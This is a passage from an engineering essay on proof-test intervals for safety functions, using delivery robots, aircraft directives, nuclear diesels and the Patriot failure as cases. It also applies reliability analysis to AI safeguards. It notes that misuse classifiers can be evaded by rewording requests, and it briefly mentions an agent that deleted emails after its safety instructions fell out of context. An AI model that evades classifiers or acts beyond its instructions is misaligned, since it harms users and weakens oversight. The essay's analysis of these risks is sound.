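If one fault in ten is shared (β = 10 per cent), the independent faults contribute 0.0001 and the shared ones 0.001, so the second chain improves the stop by a factor of nine instead of 75. For this robot, shared faults contribute more than independent ones once β exceeds about 1.3 per cent, and two radios on the same mobile network could easily share a larger fraction of their faults. Poor tests degrade a pair of chains even more than a single one. With 70 per cent coverage on both chains and the same β, the PFD rises from 0.001 to about 0.005.

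Writing the second chain's software separately helps less than one might hope. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs substantially more often than chance would predict. Hatton later analyzed the same data and found that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times better than one version, though this is far less than independence would give. If both teams work from a specification that omits wet slopes, both programs will omit them too.

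The timing of tests matters more when a system has several channels. Suppose the owner tests each of two channels once a year and checks the second whenever the first has a fault. A shared fault then stays hidden for three months on average if the tests are six months apart, compared with six months if both channels are tested together. Brissaud and colleagues studied a system of six oxygen sensors that needed any two to work. They kept three partial tests a year but moved them from months 3, 6 and 9 to roughly months 5, 8 and 10, when more sensors were likely to have failed. This lowered the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by about 10 per cent.

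The 200 robots share one software version, so a bug in one update could disable every stop, a common-cause failure. If the owner tests all the robots in one week each year, the bug could remain until the next test week, and at 20 demands a year the first emergency would probably come within three weeks of the update. If the owner instead tests one robot about every other day, the same 200 tests would find the bug within two days, provided the test can reveal it. Each robot is still tested once a year, so its individual faults stay hidden no longer than before.

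### Whether software has a failure rate

All these formulas assume a constant λ, which is a simplification even for hardware. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, describes the usual pattern, in which the failure rate starts high, levels off, and then rises as parts age. The rate stays constant only if somebody removes the weak parts before delivery and replaces the others before they wear out, as an owner can do for a brake.

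Software does not wear out, so a bug in the stop code is there from installation until somebody corrects it. The program will fail the same way each time it has the inputs and stored data that trigger the bug, and may never fail otherwise. If the yearly test always uses the same inputs and they don't trigger the bug, the test will pass every year. Because the bug does not arise at some rate over time, repeating that test more often will not find it sooner.

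Daniels and Tudor take this objection further. Many statistical models assume that a program has the same chance of failure on every run. They argue that stored data and a changing environment usually break this assumption. A program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and then fail with certainty on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run without fault for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020. In the robot, a counter that overflowed after 50 days of continuous running could disable the stop, and a technician who restarted the robot before each test would never see the fault.

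Safety standards also disagree about using failure statistics for software. According to Daniels and Tudor, the aviation software standard DO-178C rejects failure rates for software, whereas IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence from testing and past use. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes the US military's safety standard, under which a single software function's probability of failure cannot be based on historical data.

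A bug can stay the same while the situations that trigger it vary. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets this out mathematically by treating a program as a fixed rule that turns a history of inputs into an output. A small share of the possible histories leads to a wrong output. Since the outside world supplies the inputs more or less at random, the program encounters these histories at random moments. Each bug therefore produces its own series of rare failures. A theorem by Grigelionis shows that when many such series are independent and none dominates, together they approach a *Poisson process*, in which failures occur at random with a constant average rate.

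Schäbe and Braband use the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its bugs took effect only if an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. The bug had been there from the start, but the failures looked random from outside. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without such an accident before the first one, far too little to claim even SIL 1. So the statistical method, properly applied, would not have justified calling the machine safe.

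If the reply is right, the robot's software has a fixed chance p of failing at any given demand. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains how this differs from λT/2. The time-averaged PFD measures the fraction of time a function is unable to respond, whereas p is the chance that a program that is ready to respond gives the wrong result. The owner has to add the two. Suppose the stop command fails when it arrives just as the robot switches between mobile masts, and that this happens in one demand out of 200. Then p is 0.005, and the total with a perfect yearly hardware test is 0.015. Testing every month would reduce the hardware part to less than 0.001 but would not change p.

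Some software faults do behave like a stuck brake. If the stop routine hangs, it stays unavailable until somebody notices or restarts it, and λT/2 applies. A routine that hung once in two years would have a PFD of about 0.2 with yearly tests. Restarting it every night would bring the PFD below 0.001.

To estimate p, the owner has to count trials. For a low-demand function, an annex to IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reproduce requires 300 demands without a failure to support a claim of SIL 1 with 95 per cent confidence, and 3,000 for SIL 2. At 20 real demands a year, 300 would take 15 years. The yearly proof tests supply another 200 stops, but they count only if each is a realistic *test demand*, an artificial situation that requires the stop in the same way a real situation would. Three hundred stops on the depot floor provide almost no evidence that the stop will work when a robot is switching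 masts.

### The same dispute over learned models

Engineers can't trace a failure in a learned model, such as a misuse classifier, to a faulty line of code. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that methods built for random part failures suit such models even less than they suit ordinary software. The models' failures come from their design and data, and treating them as random distracts from those causes. The paper recommends defining the conditions in which the system is meant to work and assessing the hazards of the whole system under those conditions.

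*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) starts from the same observation and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A learned model fits a curve to data, so it makes errors with some probability, and engineers can give that probability a share of the total allowed. In the paper's example for SIL 1, where the limit is 0.1, hardware faults and the model each get 0.05. Half of the model's share covers its expected errors, and the other half the uncertainty of learning from a limited sample.

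Others support quantifying design faults for practical reasons. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) presents target probabilities as reasonable for learned components, because some faults are very likely to remain and methods exist for estimating how often they take effect. Hauge and colleagues make a similar case for safety equipment in general. They report that manufacturers' predictions, which often leave out design and operating errors and so in effect count them as zero, can be ten or more times better than what plants experience.

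Daniels and Tudor accept that a fixed chance of failure may be a fair model for a simple interlock that stores no data. This is a reason to build the robot's stop that way, with as little memory as possible between the command and the brake. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that Daniels and Tudor's counterexamples never met the conditions of the statistical model. This defends the mathematics but leaves open how many real programs meet those conditions. Littlewood and Strigini also dispute Daniels and Tudor's argument in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*.

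Schäbe and Braband set strict conditions: the environment must be stable and typical, failures must be rare and independent, and the owner must record every failure. They accept that the Ariane 4 code's clean record was worthless on Ariane 5, which flew a different path. For learned models, Braband and Schäbe add that the training data must represent real use. They admit that the three million failure-free hours needed for SIL 1 are hard to collect, so a simpler conventional system may have to check the model's decisions and block dangerous ones.

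Schäbe also concedes that the concept of probability fails when a hacker attacks a system. This matters for misuse safeguards because someone who wants help with a weapon rewords requests until one gets through, rather than sending them at random. A classifier that misses one harmful request in 1,000 in a test set may therefore miss every request from a person who has found the right wording.

In practice, engineers combine the two approaches. BMW did so for its first Level 3 driving system, which drives itself in limited conditions. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how statistical estimates and qualitative engineering methods together supported the system's approval. For the robot's owner, λT/2 is a sound basis for testing the brake and the radio, but the code needs separate evidence. The hardest condition to meet is that the software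 stays the same. Schäbe and Braband hold that a program whose bugs have been fixed usually counts as a new component, so the count of successful stops restarts from zero. If the fleet gets a new version every month, each version will face fewer than two real demands and about 17 yearly tests before the next one replaces it, well short of 300.

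## Setting a usage-based interval and comparing it with calendar time

The calculations for the brake and the radio have so far measured the time between tests in months and years. Calendar time suits a part that corrodes as fast in the depot as on the road, but works much less well for a part that wears out with use. A robot that drives all day shakes its cables loose far sooner than one used only for the Christmas rush, yet under a yearly schedule both are tested equally often. A usage-based interval schedules each test by how much the robot has been used since the last one.

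### What to count

An owner can count operating hours, miles, start cycles, requests or activations, and each tracks a different kind of wear. In the delivery robot, driving hours track the vibration that loosens connectors, and miles track wear on the wheels and gears. Start cycles, the number of times somebody switches the robot on, track electrical surges through its power supply. Activations track wear on the emergency brake's lining, which mileage would track poorly because the brake stays open while the robot drives.

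Makers of aircraft engines publish limits of this kind. Lycoming (2025), which builds piston engines for light aircraft, tells owners to check the cylinder baffles every 50 hours of operation, and the intake and exhaust valves every 1,000 hours or when a valve starts to stick. But an hour of operation does not always cause the same amount of wear. For engines used in crop dusting, Lycoming (2026) asks for an overhaul after 1,500 hours, or at the normal limit if that is lower. A robot that works on cobbles may need a similar adjustment to its interval.

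Requests do not wear out a classifier, but faults can build up in the software around it. A log may fill the disk, or a program may never release the memory it uses. The number of requests since the last restart is a sensible counter for these faults. (Some AI companies' safety frameworks trigger new evaluations by the computing power used in training, but that measures how much a model has changed and says little about how much it has worked.)

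### Why an owner might prefer a counter

If faults come from wear, a usage-based interval means that the units most likely to have faults are tested most often. It also avoids unnecessary tests on lightly used units, which saves money and sometimes prevents wear caused by the testing itself.

*Risk based optimization of technical specifications for operation of nuclear power plants* (Mankamo, 1993) reports that engineers commonly think test starts degrade emergency diesel generators, which power a reactor's safety systems when the grid fails. At units 1 and 2 of the Swedish plant Forsmark, staff started every diesel once a week and ran it under load on every fourth start. They came to regard the weekly starts as excessive. An analysis of seven years of operation led to a proposal to start each diesel every two weeks, with every second start under load. Each diesel would still run under load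 once every four weeks, but it would start without load only once in that time instead of three times.

In another of Mankamo's cases, technicians ran monthly tests on the instruments that measure a reactor's neutron flux. Each test involved opening and closing a drawer of electronics, which damaged the cable connectors, and this damage accounted for almost half of the effective failures. The best interval was 90 days, although any interval between one and four months gave nearly the same result. Because tests can wear out equipment, a usage counter should include them. If the owner of the delivery robots tested each emergency brake weekly for ten years, a brake would make 520 stops in tests and, on average, one in a real emergency.

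Usage limits are also easier to revise based on evidence. AIN's *Lycoming Boosts Piston Engine Time Between Overhaul to 2,600 Hours* (2026) reports that Lycoming raised the limit on many engines from 2,000 to 2,600 hours after endurance tests and a review of fleet data, but kept its calendar limit of 12 years. An engine can run for 2,600 hours on a test stand in less than four months, but it is much harder to simulate the effects of 12 years in a damp hangar.

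### Faults from acting and faults from waiting

To decide which clock suits a function, reliability engineers in the nuclear industry split its probability of failure on demand (PFD) into two parts:

PFD ≈ q + λT/2

Here q is the chance that the strain of responding makes the function fail, as when a brake spring snaps on release. The other part, λT/2, covers latent faults that arise while the function waits. (The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also subtract the product of the two parts, to avoid counting some failures twice, but this is negligible when both are small.)

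A shorter interval lowers λT/2 but leaves q unchanged, or raises it if the tests cause wear. The larger q is, the less an owner gains from testing more often. *Time-independent and time-dependent contributions to the unavailability of standby safety system components* estimates each term's share of the unavailability for three kinds of equipment, using nuclear plant failure records. The last column below applies the formula to those shares.

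| Equipment | Share of PFD from waiting | Share from acting | Cut in PFD if the interval is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-operated valves | 78% | 22% | 39% |
| Turbine-driven pumps | 78% | 22% | 39% |
| Motor-driven pumps | 37% | 63% | About 18% |

The two kinds of pump have opposite patterns, so an owner can't infer the balance from what a machine does. The share also depends on how often the plants tested, since a longer wait between tests leaves more time for faults to arise.

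Two published sources on diesels each give only one of the two parts. *Reliability Analyses of EDG Systems including Multi-Diesel Configurations* (Jockenhövel-Barttfeld, Abusharkh and Güldner, 2026) uses German data that express failures to start as a rate over time, 8.6 per million hours for large diesels. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) gives a US figure of 0.0022 failures per attempt for a group of 234 diesels. With monthly tests, the German rate converts to 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 730/2, or 0.0031 per attempt, which is close to the US figure. The two figures come from different fleets and need not match exactly.

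If a plant tests once a year, the German rate gives a PFD of 0.038. The US figure does not include T, so anyone who treated it as a pure q would still expect 0.0022, about 17 times less. *Analysis of standby and demand stress failures modes*, a report on separating the two kinds of failure, warns that misusing the models can make risk studies misleading. *Use of a Monte Carlo algorithm to establish an improved method* (1992) traces the problem to generic data, which provide estimates for only the dominant kind of failure in each component and so can lead plants to choose the wrong test interval.

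The choice of model can change the estimated failure probability even for the same machines. *Reliability of the Emergency AC-Power System at Nuclear Power Plants* (Battle, Campbell and Baranowsky, 1982) reports a failure probability of 0.025 for diesel generators when calculated as λT/2, but 0.019 when calculated as test failures divided by test starts. The study used the higher figure because many of the diesels had numerous starts spaced unevenly through the year. A start an hour after a successful one will nearly always succeed, so it adds to the count without showing the effect of a month of waiting. In real losses of grid power, two of 78 starts failed, or 0.026, though with so few failures the true figure could lie between 0.003 and 0.09.

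The robot's console log can be misleading in the same way. A trainee who presses the stop button thirty times in one afternoon adds thirty successes to the record, but all thirty show only the robot's condition that day.

A constant probability of failure per demand, q, does not call for a usage-based interval. If a brake spring is as likely to snap on its first release as on its hundredth, the owner needs a stronger spring or a second brake, rather than inspections scheduled by number of releases. When emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants started only about 94 per cent of the time, against a goal of 99 per cent for new plants, regulators commissioned a study of the causes and possible corrections, according to NRC's *Item B-56*.

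A usage counter becomes useful when operation creates latent faults. To include these, write μ for the number of such faults per operating hour and U for the operating hours between tests:

PFD ≈ q + λT/2 + μU/2

A robot that runs h hours a year accumulates U = hT operating hours in the T years between tests. Waiting and running therefore contribute equally to faults when λ = μh, where λ is the fault rate per year from waiting and μ is the fault rate per operating hour from running. If λ is 0.02 a year and μ is 4 per million operating hours, the two contributions are equal at 5,000 operating hours a year. Calendar time matters more than operating hours below that level of use, and less above it.

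### A busy robot and an idle one

Suppose the owner of the 200 robots tests each stop after 10,000 operating hours. One robot runs 5,000 hours a year and is due for a test every two years. Another runs 500 hours a year, because it serves a quiet suburb or waits as a spare. It would take 20 years to reach 10,000 hours, but it retires after ten, so its stop is never tested.

If the faults arise by calendar at 0.02 a year, the busy robot has a PFD of 0.02 × 2/2 = 0.02. For the idle robot, λT is 0.2, too large for the straight-line approximation, which would give 0.10. The exact average over ten years is

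PFD = 1 − (1 − e^(−0.2))/0.2 ≈ 0.094

Interpreted as a share of time, as in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, this means the idle robot's stop is out of order for an average of about eleven months of its ten-year life, compared with less than two and a half months for the busy robot's. By the end of the ten years, there is an 18 per cent chance that the idle robot's stop no longer works. Its hour counter shows only 5,000 hours, so the idle robot appears to need a test less than the busy one does.

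The result is reversed for faults caused by wear. If these arise at 4 per million operating hours, the busy robot averages 0.02 faults a year and the idle one 0.002.

| Test rule | Robot | Tests in ten years | PFD if faults come by calendar | PFD if faults come from wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10,000 hours | Busy | One every two years | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Every 10,000 hours | Idle | None | 0.09 | 0.01 |
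| Every year | Busy | One a year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Every year | Idle | One a year | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Under the hours rule, the idle robot is safer than the busy one even though nobody ever tests it, because it wears so little. The yearly rule tests both robots equally often, which is more than the idle robot needs and too little for the busy one, whose probability of failure on demand (PFD) is ten times as high.

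The waste is larger than the PFD suggests, because a busy robot probably also needs to make emergency stops more often. A robot's failed stops per year are roughly d × r/(2n), where d is its demands a year, r its latent faults a year and n its tests a year. For a fixed total number of tests, the owner minimises failed stops by making n proportional to √(d × r). If both demands and faults rise in proportion to hours, d and r are each ten times higher for the busy robot, so it should get ten times as many tests. Scheduling tests by an hour counter produces exactly that ratio. Compared with ten tests for each robot over ten years, 18 for the busy one and two for the idle one would cut the pair's failed stops by about 40 per cent.

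The same formula partly supports the hours rule when faults arise with calendar time. The idle robot's stop is nearly five times as likely to fail when needed, but if demands are proportional to operating hours, the busy robot's stop is needed ten times as often. The busy robot would therefore still account for about two-thirds of the pair's failed stops, and an owner could reasonably test it about three times (√10) as often as the idle one.

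The idle robot is still worth testing, because its use can increase suddenly. If the owner moves it to a busy route after eight years, it will have 4,000 hours on the counter and a 15 per cent chance that its stop has already failed. It will then drive another 6,000 hours, over more than 14 months, before its first test. Demands on the stop also don't always rise in proportion to hours driven. A spare robot may go out mainly in snow or on unfamiliar routes, when the other robots are overloaded or stuck, so each hour of driving carries more risk than usual.

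### Whichever comes first

The usual compromise is to set both a usage limit and a calendar limit, and test at whichever comes first. Lycoming's 2026 overhaul schedule gives its engines limits in both operating hours and years. Lycoming explains that the calendar limit is needed because an engine that stands idle for a long time loses a protective film of oil, and the next start can then cause abnormal wear to the soft metal of its bearings. The company therefore recommends an overhaul in the twelfth year for engines that have not reached their hour limit. Using whichever limit comes first also works for scheduling proof tests.

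Airlines commonly add a limit in flight cycles. A cycle is one take-off and landing, which pressurises the cabin and loads the landing gear once, however long the flight lasts. A short-haul aircraft may reach its cycle limit well before its flight-hour limit, while an aircraft in storage reaches only its calendar limits.

Owners who fly little lose the most under this compromise. With limits of 2,600 hours and 12 years, any engine that flies less than about 217 hours a year reaches the calendar limit first. An owner who flies 100 hours a year pays for an overhaul after 1,200 hours and gives up the other 1,400, so this owner does not benefit from the increase in the hour limit from 2,000 to 2,600.

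For the robots, the rule might be to test every 10,000 hours of use or every two years, whichever comes first. The busy robot reaches both limits at the same time, so its schedule does not change. The idle robot gets a test every two years, and if its faults arise with calendar time, its PFD falls from 0.09 to 0.02. If 40 of the 200 robots are idle and the rest are busy, the owner's workload rises from 80 tests a year to 100, and the number of robots with a failed stop at any moment falls from about seven to four. If the faults came only from wear, the extra tests would have almost no benefit, since an idle robot would have a 2 per cent chance of developing such a fault in its lifetime. An owner who does not know the cause can treat the 20 extra tests a year as a precaution against faults that arise with calendar time.

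The rule is also flawed because each limit keeps the PFD at 0.02 only for its own kind of fault. If waiting and running both cause faults, the busy robot accumulates both kinds over the same two years, and its PFD is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. To keep it at 0.02, the owner has to tighten the limits to 5,000 hours or one year, which requires 200 tests a year for the fleet.

An owner who can predict each robot's hours may do slightly better by giving each its own calendar interval. Leaving q aside, this is

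T = 2 × PFD/(λ + μh)

For a PFD of 0.02, the busy robot needs a test every year and the idle one about every 22 months, or roughly 182 tests a year for the fleet. That saves 18 tests but depends on the forecast of hours, so a robot that changes routes needs a new test date. With the pair of fixed limits, the test date adjusts automatically, provided the hour counter is right. If a technician replaces the controller and the hour count restarts from zero, the robot is still due for its test when it reaches the calendar limit.

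Before setting a usage limit or a calendar limit, the owner should work out what would cause each fault in the chain from camera to brake. One robot may need several test intervals, some measured by use and others by calendar time, because its faults may have different causes.

| Cause of the fault | Example in the delivery robot | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing or corrosion | The emergency brake seizes | Calendar time |
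| Wear from running | Vibration loosens the brake cable | Operating hours or miles |
| Wear from switching on | Surges weaken the power supply | Start cycles |
| Wear from acting | Stops wear down the brake lining | Activations, including tests |
| Build-up in software | A log fills the controller's memory | Hours or requests since the last restart |
| Ageing and wear together | A connector corrodes and works loose | Hours or calendar time, whichever comes first |
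| Strain of a single activation, with a constant chance of failure | The brake spring snaps on release | None; a stronger part or a second brake |
| A change to the system or its surroundings | An update alters the stop command | A test after each change |

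## Faults that develop without use

A robot's emergency brake keeps corroding while the robot is parked, but the usage counter doesn't advance. Some other faults develop only while a machine is running, but at a rate that its hour meter and start counter don't track. In both cases, a usage-based schedule can show that no test is due even though the safety function has already failed.

### Aircraft in storage

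US airlines parked thousands of aircraft in 2020 when the pandemic cut demand. That July, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2020-16-51* (2020) ordered checks on Boeing 737s after four reports of an engine shutting down. Fox Business' *FAA issues emergency directive on 2,000 Boeing 737 NG, Classic planes* puts the number of aircraft at about 2,000. The shutdowns were caused by a check valve in the duct that draws compressed air from the engine. The valve could corrode in storage and stick open. It might open normally at take-off power, then fail to close when the pilot reduced power to descend. The compressor would stall and the engine would not restart. Both engines of a parked aircraft are exposed to the same damp air for the same time, so both could fail on one flight.

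These valves work on every flight, but in storage they sit idle like the robot's brake. The usual counters, flight hours and flight cycles, both stop, so an aircraft that goes into storage with 300 hours left before an inspection still has 300 left four months later. A yearly calendar inspection could also have come too late, because most of these aircraft had been parked for only a few months.

The FAA instead counted any aircraft that had not flown for seven consecutive days as stored, and required an inspection before its next flight. A mechanic had to turn the valve's flapper plates by hand at least three times and check that they then moved smoothly under gravity alone. The mechanic also measured the clearance at the bushings, which had to be at least 0.1 mm. A valve that passed both checks did not need to be replaced, even if it had visible corrosion.

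The order also covered aircraft that had made ten or fewer flights since leaving storage. The FAA doesn't explain this limit, but a valve that has opened and closed on more than ten flights is presumably free of storage damage. The seven-day threshold leaves a gap, because an aircraft that flies every sixth day never counts as stored. Fox Business reports that Boeing's warning included aircraft that airlines used infrequently.

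The robots' owner could adopt a similar rule and, when a robot has been idle for a week, test its stop before it leaves the depot. The robot that runs 500 hours a year is off 94 per cent of the time, so most of its calendar faults will develop while it is off. A test before each return to work would find the detectable ones before anyone needs the stop.

### Running without a break

A machine can also fail because nobody switches it off. In an FAA directive in the Federal Register (2015), the problem was a software counter in the units that control the Boeing 787's generators. After 248 days of continuous power the counter overflows and the unit goes into failsafe mode. The aircraft has four main units, but if all four were powered up together, they would all drop out together, and the aircraft would lose its alternating current in whatever phase of flight it happened to be. (The directive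 doesn't give the counter's format. A signed 32-bit number that counts hundredths of a second overflows after 248.55 days.)

Flight hours do not measure the risk of this fault. An aircraft that flies 12 hours a day logs about 3,000 hours in 248 days, whether it stays powered throughout or mechanics remove the danger by cutting the power every night. A schedule based on restarts would be worse, because the number of restarts stays the same while the risk grows.

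Boeing found the fault in a laboratory, and the directive mentions no aircraft that had reached 248 days in service. The FAA nevertheless required airlines to cut all electrical power at least every 120 days. If an airline misses one power-down, the next falls on day 240, still eight days before the overflow. The FAA treated the rule as a stopgap, and its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced it with a requirement to install new software.

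The Patriot air defence system had a similar fault, which contributed to 28 deaths. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, reconstructs the failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. When the Patriot's radar detected a missile, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and processed radar data only from that part of the sky. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from start-up. Converting this count for the prediction introduced an error that grew by about a ten-millionth of a second with each tenth counted.

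| Hours since restart | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the search area in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After running continuously for about 20 hours, the Patriot missile defense system searched for incoming missiles in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when an Iraqi Scud missile arrived, so it did not engage the missile, which hit an army barracks.

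The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and to run for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia and Israel the army placed batteries in permanent positions, so they were no longer restarted with each move. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed the search area shifting by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials knew that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, which by simple proportion would happen after 20 hours. According to GAO, they did not use the data to calculate this limit because they assumed that nobody ran the system for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

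A limit of eight hours between restarts would have prevented the failure, but a schedule based on the number of restarts or missiles fired would not have. A weekly test might have revealed the problem, but only if technicians tested the battery at the end of a long run, before restarting it. The army later ran an endurance test to look for other problems that appear only after the system has run for a long time.

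The formula λT/2 does not describe such faults, because it assumes that they arise at random. If a function always fails after τ hours of running, and the system runs for a longer time R between restarts, the function is dead for this share of the time:

1 − τ/R

A Patriot restarted every 100 hours is impaired for 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the robots' stop has a counter that overflows after 50 days, and the owner restarts them every 90. The stop would not work for 44 per cent of the time, and 20 demands a year would lead to about nine failed stops, compared with 0.2 from random hardware faults under yearly tests. Restarting every 30 days would prevent all nine. If the owner restarts all 200 robots on the same night, their stops will also fail at the same time, as the 787's generator units would.

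AI agents can develop a version of this fault, as the email-deleting agent did when its safety instructions dropped out of its context window. The window fills during a session, so the risk depends on how much text the agent has handled in that session, not on how many sessions it has run or how long it has been in service. A tester who opens a new session and types "Stop" will probably see the agent obey, because the instructions are still in the window. To detect the fault, the tester has to give the command late in a session as long as those in real use.

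### Self-tests at start-up

Car makers detect many latent faults by testing the safety electronics each time the car starts. ISO 26262 is the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. For the two strictest of its four safety grades, the hardware part of the standard (ISO, 2018) allows up to one cycle from power-up to power-down for detecting such faults, unless the safety concept sets a different value.

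This is a usage-based interval counted in start cycles, and it suits a private car well. The standard sets the average trip at one hour for cars and ten hours for trucks and buses. If a monitoring circuit fails at a random moment in a one-hour trip, it stays broken for half an hour on average before the next start-up test. The tests must be quick because drivers won't wait. Semiconductor Engineering's *Automotive Test Moves In-System* gives a limit of about 200 milliseconds for chip tests at start-up, and perhaps ten seconds after the driver switches the car off.

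When a monitoring circuit is tested only at start-up, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) rises with the time between restarts. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that a robotaxi may start only once every ten hours. A server may run for months. Suppose the circuit develops one latent fault per million operating hours and the start-up test finds all of them. Its PFD is one in two million in a car that restarts for each one-hour trip, one in 200,000 in the robotaxi, and about one in 900 in a server that restarts every 90 days.

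The change also undermines the safety case. NXP, a chip maker, advises on its support forum that the self-test should run at least once per detection interval if designers want to count it as protection against latent faults. An operator who keeps the detection interval used for private cars but restarts its vehicles far less often no longer meets that condition.

On some hardware, the full test cannot run while the car is driving. NVIDIA's *IST* describes a self-test for the company's self-driving computer that begins during a cold boot and takes control of the entire chip. According to NVIDIA's *Key-IST Usage Requirements*, an ordinary boot returns the previous test's result even if no new test has run. A newly logged pass may therefore come from a test run weeks earlier, so the auditor should look for evidence that somebody requested a test on that date and that it finished.

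Chip designers are moving some of these tests into normal operation. A computer with four processors can take one offline at a time and test it while the other three control the car. Another method splits a test into ten pieces and runs one every few hundred milliseconds. However, a test must not begin during emergency braking, and the car may have to brake while a test is running. *Non-interfering On-line and In-field SoC Testing* (2024) proposes a processor that interleaves several streams of instructions, so that tests can run without interrupting normal work. For a fleet that returns to a depot to charge, a scheduled nightly cold boot may be simpler than any of these.

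Self-tests also don't cover the faults that drivers used to notice. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) advises designers to list the checks that drivers now make for latent faults, because someone or something else must make them in a driverless car. Designers then have to decide whether making each check once, at the start of a drive, is enough. A tyre-pressure check may need a short drive before the car takes its first passenger.

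### Faults that come with the date

The software and organisation around an AI system can also go out of date. Suppose the delivery robots obey a stop command only if it carries a digital signature, which they check against a certificate valid for two years. When the certificate expires, all 200 robots start rejecting the command at once. If position reports use a different certificate, deliveries continue and nobody notices. Testing one robot every other day would catch this as quickly as it catches a bug in a shared update, however long that robot had run since its last test. An alarm a month before expiry would prevent the failure, and a tester can simulate expiry by setting one robot's clock forward.

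Passwords and access keys can expire, sometimes because nobody has used them. Many organisations automatically disable accounts after a few months without a login. This can easily happen to an account that exists only for emergencies, so staff may be unable to log in when they need to shut down a model.

The people named in a shutdown plan may also leave. If 15 per cent of a firm's staff leave each year, there is a 28 per cent chance that a given person named in a two-year-old plan has left. If the plan needs two people to approve a shutdown, the chance that at least one has left is 48 per cent. If either can approve it alone, the chance that both have left is about 8 per cent. These figures assume that people leave independently, which isn't true in a round of layoffs. Calling everyone on the list each quarter takes a few minutes. The caller should also ask each person to log in, since a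 correct telephone number doesn't show that the person still has access.

Vibration during use can push sensors out of alignment, but so can ageing and changes in temperature. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that in self-driving vehicles such changes build up unnoticed until the safety margin has gone. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) models sensor drift in a car's electric power steering. The system can always detect a sensor that stops, but a drifting sensor seems to work while giving wrong values, which only a comparison with other sensors reveals. If two sensors drift, they can outvote the good one, and the car may start to steer itself. A start-up test that checks only whether each sensor responds would pass drifting sensors. For the robot's camera, a technician could park the robot in front of a marked board once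 a month and compare the picture with the known positions of the marks.

The data that reaches a learned model can also drift away from its training data while the model stays the same. People adopt new slang, and those who want to misuse a model find new ways to phrase requests. These changes happen at much the same pace on a platform with ten million requests a day as on one with 20,000. If the owner tests the misuse classifier after every 100 million requests, the large platform gets a test every ten days and the small one every 14 years. A change-triggered test doesn't help much with slow drift, because the surroundings don't change on any single day. The test also needs recent examples, because an unchanged classifier will keep passing the test set it passed two years ago.

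### Whether a better counter would be enough

For a known fault, a counter matched to that fault is more precise than a general calendar limit and usually means fewer tests. Hours since restart would have tracked the Patriot's clock error, days since the last flight would have tracked the 737's corrosion, and a certificate's expiry date is known from the day it is issued.

The 787's later history shows where it falls short. In 2016, a year after the generator directive, the FAA acted on a second fault. AVweb's *Dreamliner Reset AD Issued* reports that all three flight control modules could reset at once if an aircraft stayed powered for more than 21 days. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) describes a third fault, which could appear after 51 days and affected the monitor that checks whether flight data is out of date. If the monitor failed silently and a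 network switch then failed, both pilots could see old airspeed or altitude readings displayed as current.

All three faults depended on time since power-up, which an airline could have recorded from the first delivery. But in 2015 the FAA knew of only one dangerous length of time, 248 days, and the 120-day limit it set was too long to prevent the other two faults. An airline that cut the power every 20 days, perhaps during other maintenance, would have avoided all three without knowing about them. This seems to be uncommon, since airliners usually stay powered for weeks or more, according to an account published by the International Federation of Airworthiness.

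A calendar limit covers unknown faults only if it is short enough, and nobody can calculate the right length for a fault they have not discovered. One defensible limit is the longest run anyone has tested. If the robots' longest endurance test lasted 30 days, the owner has no evidence about day 31 and should restart them before then. The FAA put the labour for one power-down of a 787 at $85, so cutting the power every 21 days instead of every 120 would cost about $1,480 per aircraft a year instead of $260, not counting any lost flying time. Restarts also carry risks, including the electrical surges that a count of start cycles tracks.

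A restart also differs from a proof test. It clears a clock error or an overflowing counter, but it does not fix a corroded brake or an expired certificate. Because a restart can also destroy evidence of faults, the owner should press the stop button before restarting the robot, while it is still in the state that weeks of running have produced.

A calendar test can also catch faults unrelated to ageing. The flag that turned off Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms was a configuration fault. Tests scheduled by the number of exchanges would have come due many times in the eleven months it lasted, if anyone had attached a counter. A quarterly test of every platform would have found the fault within three months, without anyone having to guess its cause, provided the contractor platforms were on the list.

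## Faults that ordinary use does not reveal

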